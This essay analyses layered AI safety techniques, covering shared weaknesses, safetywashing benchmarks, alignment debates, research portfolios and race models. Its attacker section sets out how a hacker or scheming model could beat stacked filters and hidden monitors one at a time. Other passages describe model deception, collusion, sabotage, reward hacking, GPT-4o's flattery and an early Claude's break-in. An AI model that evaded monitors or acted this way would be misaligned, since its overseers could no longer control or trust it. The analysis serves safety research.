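RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer that used all three would still be exposed to those five. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but cost too much for companies in a race.

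Dung and Mai find those two promising on paper because they have the fewest weaknesses. They also see potentially large gains from combining debate with representation engineering. In the table, dangerous generalisation is the only weakness that both clearly have. They add that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or fits with current training.

### Does the pair hold up?

The entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, in an analysis they call "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table also disagree in places. In the table, they mark it as unclear whether capability jumps are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but in the text they conclude that they are. They also mark deception and collusion as not being failure modes for iterated amplification, but warn in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.

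The disagreement about representation engineering matters more for the pair. Dung and Mai write in their closing discussion that representation engineering is prone to early deception but not to the other weaknesses, which would leave the pair with no shared weakness. The table's entry is more believable because the detailed analysis supports it with the argument that training a model against its internal signs of deception may teach it to deceive more effectively.

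A larger problem is that debate's tick for early deception means only that debate would still work on a model with deceptive tendencies. Representation engineering may fail on such a model, and debate alone would then have to keep the system safe. Dung and Mai accept this when they define redundant techniques as each "meant to be sufficient to ensure safety". But neither technique is close to sufficient today. Even the UK's safety-case sketch for debate depends on guarantees that nobody can yet give, and on a setting that tolerates mistakes.

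Two layers can also fail at the same time for different reasons. Early deception can defeat representation engineering, and collusion can defeat debate. Suppose deception and collusion each have a 20% chance of occurring. If they are independent, both occur 4% of the time. But a model that deceives its developers is probably more willing to collude with another copy of itself. If 80% of deceptive models would collude, both layers fail 16% of the time, even though the table lists neither condition as a shared weakness.

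Comparing columns can therefore make a combination look much better than it is. By this method, representation engineering and Scientist AI would be a perfect pair, since every column has a tick for at least one of them. But both protections fail if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and their models turn out to be deceptive. The table is good evidence that the cheap techniques have too much in common, because a shared weakness is enough to defeat them together, but much weaker evidence that techniques without a shared weakness will make up for each other's failures.

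Many partial techniques don't back each other up, because they address different pathways to harm. The example company's hacking filter removes 36 units of expected harm, and its monitor removes 15 units from sabotage. Together they remove 51 units, but if the filter fails, the monitor does nothing to reduce the harm from hacking.

### An attacker who looks for the gaps

In the arithmetic so far, we have treated failures as accidents, but a hacker or a scheming model can search for an approach that gets past every layer.

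Suppose two independent filters each miss 10% of attacks, so 1% get past both. An attacker who tries 300 different attacks has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Attacking is much easier if the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt. They can find a trick that beats one filter in about 10 tries, find a trick that beats the other in about 10 more, and then combine them. That takes about 20 tries, compared with an average of 100 for trying complete attacks at random. Each extra filter adds only about 10 tries for an attacker who can beat the filters separately, but multiplies the number of tries by 10 for one who has to beat them all at once. With ten filters, the first attacker needs about 100 tries and the second needs about ten billion.

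The usual reply is that the attacker may not know every layer. If the system gives the same refusal whichever filter blocked the request, an outsider can't work out how to get past the filters one at a time. Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker has a 36% chance of avoiding one after 20 failures and a 0.6% chance after 100. A scheming model inside a company faces a similar problem, because it can't practise against a hidden monitor without risking discovery.

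This reply is fairly strong for outsiders, as long as they can't simply open new accounts, but weaker for capable models. A model's training data may describe common safety methods, or the model may have helped write the monitoring code. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. Secrecy also prevents outside reviewers from checking the protection.

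An attacker can't always combine the tricks that get past individual layers. Disguising a request heavily enough to get past a filter, for example, might stop the model from giving a useful answer. Layers protect best against attackers when the tricks needed to get past one are incompatible with those needed for another, and when at least one layer detects failed attempts.

### What one more layer is worth

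Nuclear safety analysts measure how much each component matters by changing it in a model of the whole plant. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component were missing, divided by the present risk. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if the component never failed.

The same measures apply to the company's sabotage pathway. The model has a 10% chance of attempting sabotage that would cause 3,000 units of harm, so the expected harm without protections is 300 units. Code reviewers miss 20% of attempts, the monitor misses half of what remains, and checks on the results miss half of what remains after that. If no single cause defeats all three protections, the expected harm falls to 15 units. But suppose that in 4% of attempts the model has worked out how all three operate and gets past them. The expected harm is then 300 × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 26.4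 units.

| Change to the protections | Expected harm | Compared with 26.4 units |
|---|---|---|
| No code review | 84 | 3.2 times as much |
| No monitor | 40.8 | 1.5 times as much |
| No checks on results | 40.8 | 1.5 times as much |
| Any one protection is perfect, except in the 4% | 12 | 55% less |
| The model never works out all three | 15 | 43% less |

The monitor's risk achievement worth of 1.5 looks modest because the other protections back it up. The checks on results have the same score. If a company dropped both because of their low scores, the expected harm would rise to 69.6 units, 2.6 times the present figure. The measures are calculated by changing one component at a time, so they can fail to show how much two components depend on each other.

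How much harm a technique removes also depends on which protections are already in place. On its own, the monitor would remove 144 units. Added after code review, it removes 28.8, and as the last of the three protections it removes 14.4. Tested separately, the three would remove 77%, 48% and 48% of the harm, which adds up to 173%, but together they remove 91%. Coverage figures from separate tests therefore can't be added up, and a developer needs to know what a technique would add to the protections already in place.

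The company might have two candidates for a fourth protection. The first stops half of the sabotage that gets past the others, but it is also useless in the 4% of attempts where the model has worked everything out. It would remove 7.2 units. The second stops only 30% but works equally well in every case, perhaps because it limits what the model can reach instead of trying to recognise sabotage. It would remove 7.9 units, so it is the better choice despite its worse test score.

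## Do researchers give partial techniques too much credit or too little?

Anyone who chose between the company's two candidate protections by their test scores would give one too much credit and the other too little. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether their whole field makes mistakes like this, and in which direction.

### Does most research avoid the hard part?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares of MIRI accused most of the field of working on the wrong things. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to carry over to almost everything while the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't. A technique that works only before that point would cover very little of the harm he expects.

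He sorted about fifteen approaches by whether they dealt with this problem. About three addressed part of it, all with support from MIRI, which he says is because MIRI tries to fund such work. One or two others might help if they worked far better than he expected, and two might make AI slightly safer. At least nine assumed the problem away or were attempts to get around it. He predicted that people would die because the problem had not been tackled.

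One of the nine was Truthful AI, a 2021 proposal by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues to develop AI systems that don't state falsehoods. People could ask a reliably truthful AI whether it was plotting against them, and fix the problem early. Soares objected that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed at any goal, even one as simple as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond, which is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, because it depends on what the listener believes, what counts as manipulation, and what an honest speaker may leave out. So in his view, the plan assumes that people have already solved a harder problem than aiming an AI at diamond.

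Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that Truthful AI was never an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would make society better able to deal with hard problems, and would attract people who might then discover something useful for alignment. He also said that he couldn't see the hard part clearly, and that working on it too early would probably produce work that missed the point. This is a good answer to the charge that he had overlooked the problem. But Truthful AI said in its appendix on alignment that truthfulness at scale "might provide a solution outright", while warning that researchers would meet many of the same difficulties on the way, so a reader could easily have given the proposal more credit than Cotton-Barratt wanted.

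Soares also criticised eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The idea is to train a second system, called a reporter, alongside the AI to answer questions about what the AI knows. Soares had two objections:

- The AI might gain its most dangerous abilities outside training, much as people gained technology through culture and not through their genes. Developers might then have no easy way to train the bad behaviour out.
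- The AI's new concepts might become unreadable to the reporter. Soares imagines someone scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, who has more or less decoded the visual cortex and is then lost when a primate starts reasoning about topology.

If the reporter were clever enough to keep up, developers would have to keep it honest, which brings back the problem with Truthful AI.

Christiano replied in the comments that training would update the reporter together with the AI, one small step at a time, so the reporter wouldn't have to interpret an alien mind that was already fully formed. That doesn't help with abilities gained outside training, so his team writes down specific ways an AI might gain such abilities, such as long chains of logical deduction or trial and error after release, and checks whether a proposed method would still work. Some of these cases posed real problems, but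 he had found none that ruled out the approach. He wanted Soares to describe a case in which the reporter would fail, and said that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Christiano's approach fails if making the difficulty concrete is itself the hard part. Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't have to mean formal. He only wanted examples of particular approaches failing, and he said the existing approaches all failed for more basic reasons than a sharp left turn.

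Christiano seems right about method, since nobody can repair a technique in response to an objection that is too vague to show where the technique fails. Soares could still be right about the risk. A danger that nobody can describe precisely belongs on the line for unknown pathways.

Much of the dispute is about how AI will develop, not how the techniques work. Rohin Shah, another researcher discussed in Soares's post, replied that his plans don't deal with the sharp left turn because he thinks it unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment would cause 100 units of harm if there is a sharp left turn and 25 if there isn't, and that a technique removes none of the harm in the first case and half in the second.

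Two people who agree completely about what the technique does can still disagree about its coverage if they assign different probabilities to a sharp left turn. Someone who puts the chance at 20% expects 40 units of harm (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25). The technique removes 10 of them, so its coverage is 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects 92.5 units, of which the technique removes 1.25, so its coverage is 1.4%.

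Soares's survey is also one person's judgement. He wrote most of the other side's arguments himself, as imaginary dialogues, and says he didn't get feedback from most of the people in them.

### Is a mostly aligned AI mostly safe?

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* answers no, but adds that partial alignment would probably still be catastrophic. People who really understood what they were doing could design an AI with some tolerance for error. But an AI that behaves well 95% of the time won't necessarily produce an outcome that is 95% good. Slow progress wouldn't remove the danger either, because AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many important ways from the first ones powerful enough to make a failure irreversible.

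Whether a technique that works 95% of the time is good enough depends on what happens in the other 5%. If the failures are small, separate mistakes, the AI does about a twentieth of the damage it would do by always misbehaving. If a single mistake could be irreversible, an AI that makes 100 decisions has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, if the mistakes are independent).

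People who expect gradual progress think developers will be able to recover from most failures. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 account of this dispute, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can learn from many failures, because models improve smoothly and cost too much for a new one to gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and he applies the lower estimate even if alignment research makes no further progress.

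But researchers can only learn from failures they notice, and Anthropic took months to discover the break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6. The people Transformer interviewed also mostly agree that the real test is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

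Garriga-Alonso also argues that models trained on human writing already understand human values fairly well. Soares had complained in 2022 that people would treat this as evidence against him, even though he had never predicted that language models would struggle with ethical questions. He worries that an AI could understand human values perfectly without pursuing them. The understanding is still useful, because a written constitution would have little effect on a model that couldn't understand it.

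Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends imperfect methods but is not very optimistic. He once believed interpretability could make people highly confident that an advanced AI was safe, but he now doubts that any current approach can do this for superintelligence. Interpretability tools miss things, there are no known correct answers to check their results against, and failing to find deception doesn't show there isn't any. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

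But Nanda points out that tests of a model's outward behaviour have equally deep flaws, so it would be inconsistent to reject interpretability for lacking a certainty that no other method provides. He would use it as one of several safety methods. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple programs that look for a known pattern in a model's internal activity. He also argues that a method can be worth having even if it stops working at superintelligence, because less capable systems could be dangerous too.

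Soares partly agrees. He wants more interpretability research and thinks it would make some other plan more effective, but he doesn't think that plan exists yet.

### How a technique gets too much credit

One reason partial techniques get too much credit is that the tests are easy. Published defences often do much worse once attackers adapt to them, and tests of AI agents tend to be mild in other ways. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks of how safely agents behave and found that 34 run in a sandbox and 26 give the agent only a constrained set of tools.

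The next problem is that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score. A correlation of 1 means an identical order. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

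| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Doesn't discriminate in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
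| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Suppose a developer trains a larger model with a new honesty method, and its TruthfulQA score rises from 60 to 75. If the larger model would have scored 73 without the method, the method deserves credit for only 2 of the 15 points.

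The way a test is scored can have the same effect. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lower scores are better, but the score also improves as accuracy rises. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets a better score of 0.05. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

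A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and model capability means that the problem will probably shrink without a special technique. The benchmark can still have value, since more capable models may really be better at avoiding falsehoods. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

Later studies found further problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently, and several kinds correlated more closely with capability than with one another. In one widely used bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlated more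 closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this test as their only bias result for new models.

Some benchmarks did measure something distinct. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so a developer that reports only how well its model refuses harmful requests may be hiding a drawback.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that 37 alignment behaviours share a general factor, which seems to conflict with what Desai and colleagues found. The difference may arise because that study evaluated every behaviour within one framework, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to agree even when their subjects differ.

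*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

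Small samples also produced misleading results. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

These studies are the best systematic evidence in the dispute, but they examined the tests and did not measure how much credit researchers give the results. Some researchers surely know that TruthfulQA tracks capability.

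People also quote efficacy as if it were coverage, like calling the example company's filter an 80% solution when it covers 36% of the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, regardless of how severe a failure would be.

The last cause is that researchers work where results are easy to get. In a postmortem of the field in December 2024, Wentworth compared alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. He says people arrive wanting to work on the hard parts, can't find a way to start, and drift towards problems where they can make progress. Ren and colleagues suggest other social causes, including companies' public relations and researchers' need to make grant applications sound relevant to safety.

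All of this is plausible but mostly anecdotal. Wentworth isn't a neutral judge, because his own research was one of the few agendas that Soares praised. A proper test would take a sample of papers, record what each claimed to have solved, and check a few years later how much of that held up.

### How a technique gets too little credit

The most obvious way to give a partial technique too little credit is to expect it to solve the whole problem. Russell's target of making AI millions of times safer may be right for a whole system, but no single technique will achieve it. By that standard, a technique that makes a system ten times safer is a failure, although two or three such techniques could prevent a lot of harm even if their effects partly overlapped.

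It is also a mistake to judge a technique by itself if its designers meant it to work with others. Suppose a probe flags 5% of an AI's actions, including 90% of the harmful ones. Using it alone to block actions would be a nuisance, because nearly everything it blocked might be harmless. But suppose the developer also has a slower monitor that detects 80% of the harmful actions it checks, and can run it on only 5% of actions. The monitor would catch 4% of all harmful actions if it checked a random 5%, but 72% if it checked the ones the probe flagged. Anthropic's newer classifiers save computing power in roughly this way.

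Critics also fault ELK for leaving the rest of alignment unsolved. That is weak evidence against its value, because its designers meant it to supply one ingredient of a solution, a way of finding out what an AI knows.

Finally, people may dismiss a failed method without counting what it taught. In early debate experiments, debaters could hide a flaw in a long argument, and that failure led to the prover-estimator version. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes a similar change. His team had hoped to reverse-engineer models, but now chooses work it can test on today's models, using tasks connected to a specific safety goal. In one of his examples, Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, researchers had to try more complex methods to learn that simply adjusting a model's internal activity worked better.

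There are large studies of safety benchmarks, but none of techniques that get too little credit. The evidence for too little credit consists of individual disputes and researchers' accounts of their own work. That doesn't show that it is rarer than too much credit, because researchers who abandon a technique too early leave few results to study.

### Nine years of learning from human feedback

RLHF has had both too much credit and too little. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People picked the better of two short clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the fairly modest claim that people could train an AI to do something they could recognise but couldn't write down as a formula. OpenAI also reported that a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between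 the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

In 2022 OpenAI showed that RLHF worked on language models. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Safetywashing can't explain this result, because InstructGPT was more than a hundred times smaller. But InstructGPT had also learned from example answers that people wrote, so not all of the improvement came from RLHF. The comparison also measured which answers people liked, not which were safe.

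Critics thought RLHF would fail when it mattered most. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable enough model would learn to do whatever earned high ratings, including deceiving its raters. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the method's problems and separated those that better practice could fix from those that needed a different approach, such as people's inability to judge very difficult work. Christiano wrote the same year that he had never seen RLHF as the whole answer. He thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on the harder problems.

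The safetywashing study gives some support to both sides. MT-Bench, which measures whether a model gives the kind of answers people prefer, mostly tracked capability. Some of the best base models, which had no chat training, scored higher than many chat models, so a good score is weak evidence of what RLHF achieved. Sycophancy got worse as chat models became more capable, as the critics would expect. But it got worse in base models at almost the same rate (−0.66, compared with −0.67 in chat models), so RLHF can't be the only cause.

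In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials with users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.

By late 2026, RLHF had helped produce assistants that usually follow instructions and refuse plainly harmful requests. Most people who use AI benefit from this every day, so critics who saw RLHF only as a distraction from the hard part gave it too little credit. But the reward-hacking study found that good behaviour in chat did not reliably carry over to agentic work, and RLHF had not provided a way to train models on work that people can't judge. The second problem had already appeared in 2017 with the robot hand, on a task so simple that anyone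 could see the trick from another angle.

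## How should effort be divided when every technique is partial?

People who fund alignment research have to choose projects before researchers agree on how much of the problem each technique covers. RLHF may cover most of the problem if alignment turns out to be easy and very little if it is hard, and nobody knows which is true. The usual answer is to fund a portfolio of projects suited to different levels of difficulty.

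Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave an early version of this argument, with three scenarios:

- Optimistic: existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- Intermediate: catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

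Anthropic expected its techniques to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to show that safety techniques can't work and to warn others. It gave no probabilities for the three scenarios, so outsiders couldn't check whether its spending matched its beliefs.

In a March 2025 essay, Carlsmith separates the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, which nobody can change, from how well people respond to them. The chance of avoiding disaster is then the average chance of coping with each level of difficulty, weighted by how likely that level is. People can improve that chance with better techniques, but also with better measurement of risk and more restraint in building AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since supported restraint, calling in September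 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up.

### Three projects

Suppose a funder is choosing between three projects, each of which helps in only one kind of world. The last two columns show how many percentage points each project adds to the overall chance of success, according to an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist gives easy, medium and hard worlds probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the pessimist gives them 20%, 30% and 50%.

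| Project | Chance of success in its world | Optimist's gain | Pessimist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy worlds) | Rises from 90% to 98% | 4 | 1.6 |
| B (medium worlds) | Rises from 40% to 60% | 6 | 6 |
| C (hard worlds) | Rises from 5% to 15% | 2 | 5 |

For example, A's gain for the optimist is 50% of 8 points. The two funders disagree sharply about how hard alignment is, but both should fund B first, and they differ only on what to fund next. A beats B only for someone who thinks easy worlds are more than 2.5 times as likely as medium ones, and C beats B only for someone who thinks hard worlds are more than twice as likely as medium ones.

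People who agree about the difficulty can still want different projects, because they may disagree about how much each one would help. If the pessimist thought C would raise the chance of success in hard worlds only from 5% to 6%, C's gain would fall from 5 points to 0.5. Soares disagrees with much of the field on both questions, and it would help if people arguing about priorities said which one they dispute.

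Carlsmith thinks we should aim for the best marginal gain, not safety in every possible case. A funder who insisted on preparing for the worst case would choose C, which is the optimist's worst option and still leaves an 85% chance of failure in hard worlds. Carlsmith gives the example of researchers who focus so much on "provably safe" AI that they neglect more ordinary improvements. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans under which everyone dies if it is. These positions are compatible, because C may well be worth funding even though it can't make hard worlds safe.

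### What the example leaves out

The funder here only wants the highest chance of success, so B should get all the research money if every grant to B would achieve as much as the one before. Investors spread their money to avoid a terrible year, but that reason doesn't apply to this funder.

The case for a mix comes from diminishing returns. Suppose each further grant to a project achieves half as much as the previous one. An optimist with three grants should give two to B and one to A, which gains 13 points (6 + 3 + 4). Giving one grant to each project would gain 12, and giving all three to B would gain 10.5. But a small funder doesn't need to fund a mix. If other people have already given B two grants, a third would add only 1.5 points, so A is the better choice.

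Comparing projects one at a time also fails when methods work only together. Suppose one team builds a detector for scheming and another finds a way to train scheming out of a model once it is detected. Neither method helps alone, but together they raise the chance of success in medium worlds by 30 points. That is worth 9 points overall, more than B, but a funder who looked at each proposal separately would reject both.

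Other methods are hard to combine. Dung and Mai explain that debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but today's models learn most of their abilities first. A developer might therefore have to choose between methods that a funder had counted as complementary. Dung and Mai still see value in keeping some of these methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for instance, a developer could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely, but only if somebody had already developed it. Because techniques can fail together, Dung and Mai would often favour one that fails differently from the rest over a more reliable one.

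Finally, some projects show how difficult alignment is. An optimist with one grant to give would choose B, for an average gain of 6 points. If the optimist could learn the difficulty first and then choose the right project, the average gain would be 12 points (0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10), so perfect information would add 6 points, as much as B itself.

Information is worth even more if it leads people to stop. Suppose a test detects half of all hard worlds, and its warning raises the chance of avoiding disaster in those worlds from 5% to 80% by getting people to hold off. For the optimist, the test adds 7.5 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding disaster (0.2 × 0.5 × 75), more than any of the three projects.

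Anthropic called finding out which scenario we are in one of its top priorities. It also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which greatly limits what tests can show today. Suppose current models would behave well in 90% of the worlds where alignment is hard and in all the others. Seeing them behave well would then lower the optimist's probability that alignment is hard only from 20% to about 18%.

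### Wei Dai's argument

The gains in the table leave out any effect a project has on when companies deploy AI. Suppose A makes today's models behave so well that companies deploy the next ones sooner, and the lost research time cuts the chance of success in medium worlds from 40% to 25%. That subtracts 4.5 points, so A's gain of 4 points becomes a loss of half a point.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that this kind of harm is common. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until someone solves it. A chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons is an example. A problem is illegible if they are likely to overlook it or fail to understand it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible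 ones. Making an illegible problem legible doesn't have this drawback, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem.

Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, because most readers would dismiss them. He soon published a list. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) includes the danger of relying on AI for safety research when it isn't good enough at philosophy, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

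Suppose a company's AI has a visible problem and a hidden one, and deploying it with the hidden problem unsolved leads to disaster. Suppose also that researchers have a 10% chance of solving the hidden problem each year (the numbers here are invented). If the company waits five years for a fix to the visible problem, the chance that the hidden one is solved by then is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If an early fix leads the company to deploy after two years instead, the chance is only 19% (1 − 0.9²), so the early fix more than halves the chance of a safe deployment.

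Now suppose the company would deploy after two years regardless, and that the visible problem, if left unfixed, would cause a disaster half the time. The fix then doubles the chance of a safe deployment, from 9.5% to 19%. Someone unsure how the company would behave should welcome the fix if the chance that the company would have waited is below about 30%.

Many of the replies to Dai dispute this point. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up deployment. That is true, but it narrows the argument considerably, since there may be few such problems.

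Another commenter called the model "far too simplified" and took Carlsmith as the test case. Carlsmith had just left his job at a grant-making foundation to help Anthropic design Claude's character, and the news had made Dai uneasy. The commenter argued that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the document describing its character was mediocre, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse document. This seems right about his case. The commenter also pointed out that problems become easier to work on as they become visible, because researchers can run experiments on them.

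Dai also mentions Christiano's defence of RLHF as a step towards harder problems, an argument that would apply to work on other legible problems too. In the example, if fixing the visible problem raised the yearly chance of solving the hidden one from 10% to 25%, the chance of a solution within two years would be 44%, slightly better than the 41% from waiting five years at 10%.

One practical way to choose projects under these conditions is to use a question that AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked in a 2023 talk. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* quotes him imagining a company that is close to building transformative AI, with less careful rivals not far behind, and asking what technical research done now would improve its alignment plan. Work that passes this test largely avoids Dai's objection, because the company is already in a hurry.

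### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more extreme argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will only help her fall from higher up, so giving it to her would be wrong. If AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures get worse as it gets more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure does harm too.

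The conclusion depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose the first failure would do 10 units of harm now, or 1,000 if a safety measure postponed it. The measure is harmful if failure is still bound to happen, but helpful if it brings the chance of ever failing below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can make failure that unlikely, because every measure relies at some point on fallible people and equipment, and precise control is harder to achieve than damage.

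They consider the reply that people could limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. This is a good reply for many partial techniques, since backups and limits on what a model can access reduce the harm failures do and don't just postpone them. Their argument is strongest against a technique that prevents small failures but does nothing about large ones.

### What competition does to a fix

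Economists have studied whether developers would offset a safety improvement by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough lets them build the same system with less risk, or a more powerful one with the same risk. Competition pushes them towards the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

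In the model, companies that don't care about safety are already pushing performance as far as they can, so any fix makes them safer. Small fixes may achieve nothing at fairly careful companies, which have been holding performance back and can increase it once they have the fix. Dai's argument also applies mainly to careful companies, because they would have waited. However, Modeling Cooperation adds that a fix raises total risk above its original level only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. The model is therefore better evidence that fixes can be wasted than that they do harm.

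Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which a fix clearly does harm. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. Both firms are in danger whenever the leading one gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, the firms can settle into keeping pace with safety research, which involves no risk in the model. If the danger is low, they race, so a fix that reduces the danger can lead them to start racing.

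Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1. Suppose also that firms risk disaster at some constant rate while they are ahead of safety research. In the simplest version of the model, endless racing isn't an equilibrium if that rate is above 1, and lasting restraint isn't one if it is below 0.5. A fix that cuts the rate from 1.2 to 0.4 removes two-thirds of the danger of getting ahead. But firms that had held back now race, so the rate of disaster they actually face rises from zero to 0.4.

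Speeding up safety research has the opposite effect. If it advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, racing would stop being an equilibrium even with a danger of 0.4, because getting ahead would bring little extra profit. So it matters whether a project makes unsafe AI somewhat less dangerous or helps safety research keep up. The result assumes two firms that observe each other's progress and care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built.

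*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares safety work with a limit on speed. In its model, three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Making each of them spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers that chance to 53.6%. A rule that slows all three, so that the most dangerous period lasts 69 months instead of 18, lowers it to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a scenario and isn't an estimate, and the size of the speed rule's advantage depends on it. Safety work reduces risk in this model, but much less than the speed rule does, which is a reason to include work on restraint in the portfolio.

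A fix can also change which companies lead. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that without regulation only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and leave reckless ones in the lead. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post's weakest premise, by its own account, may be that safeguards slow companies down much. Falling behind might also make a cautious company less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, although players in a laboratory game have far less to lose than a company.

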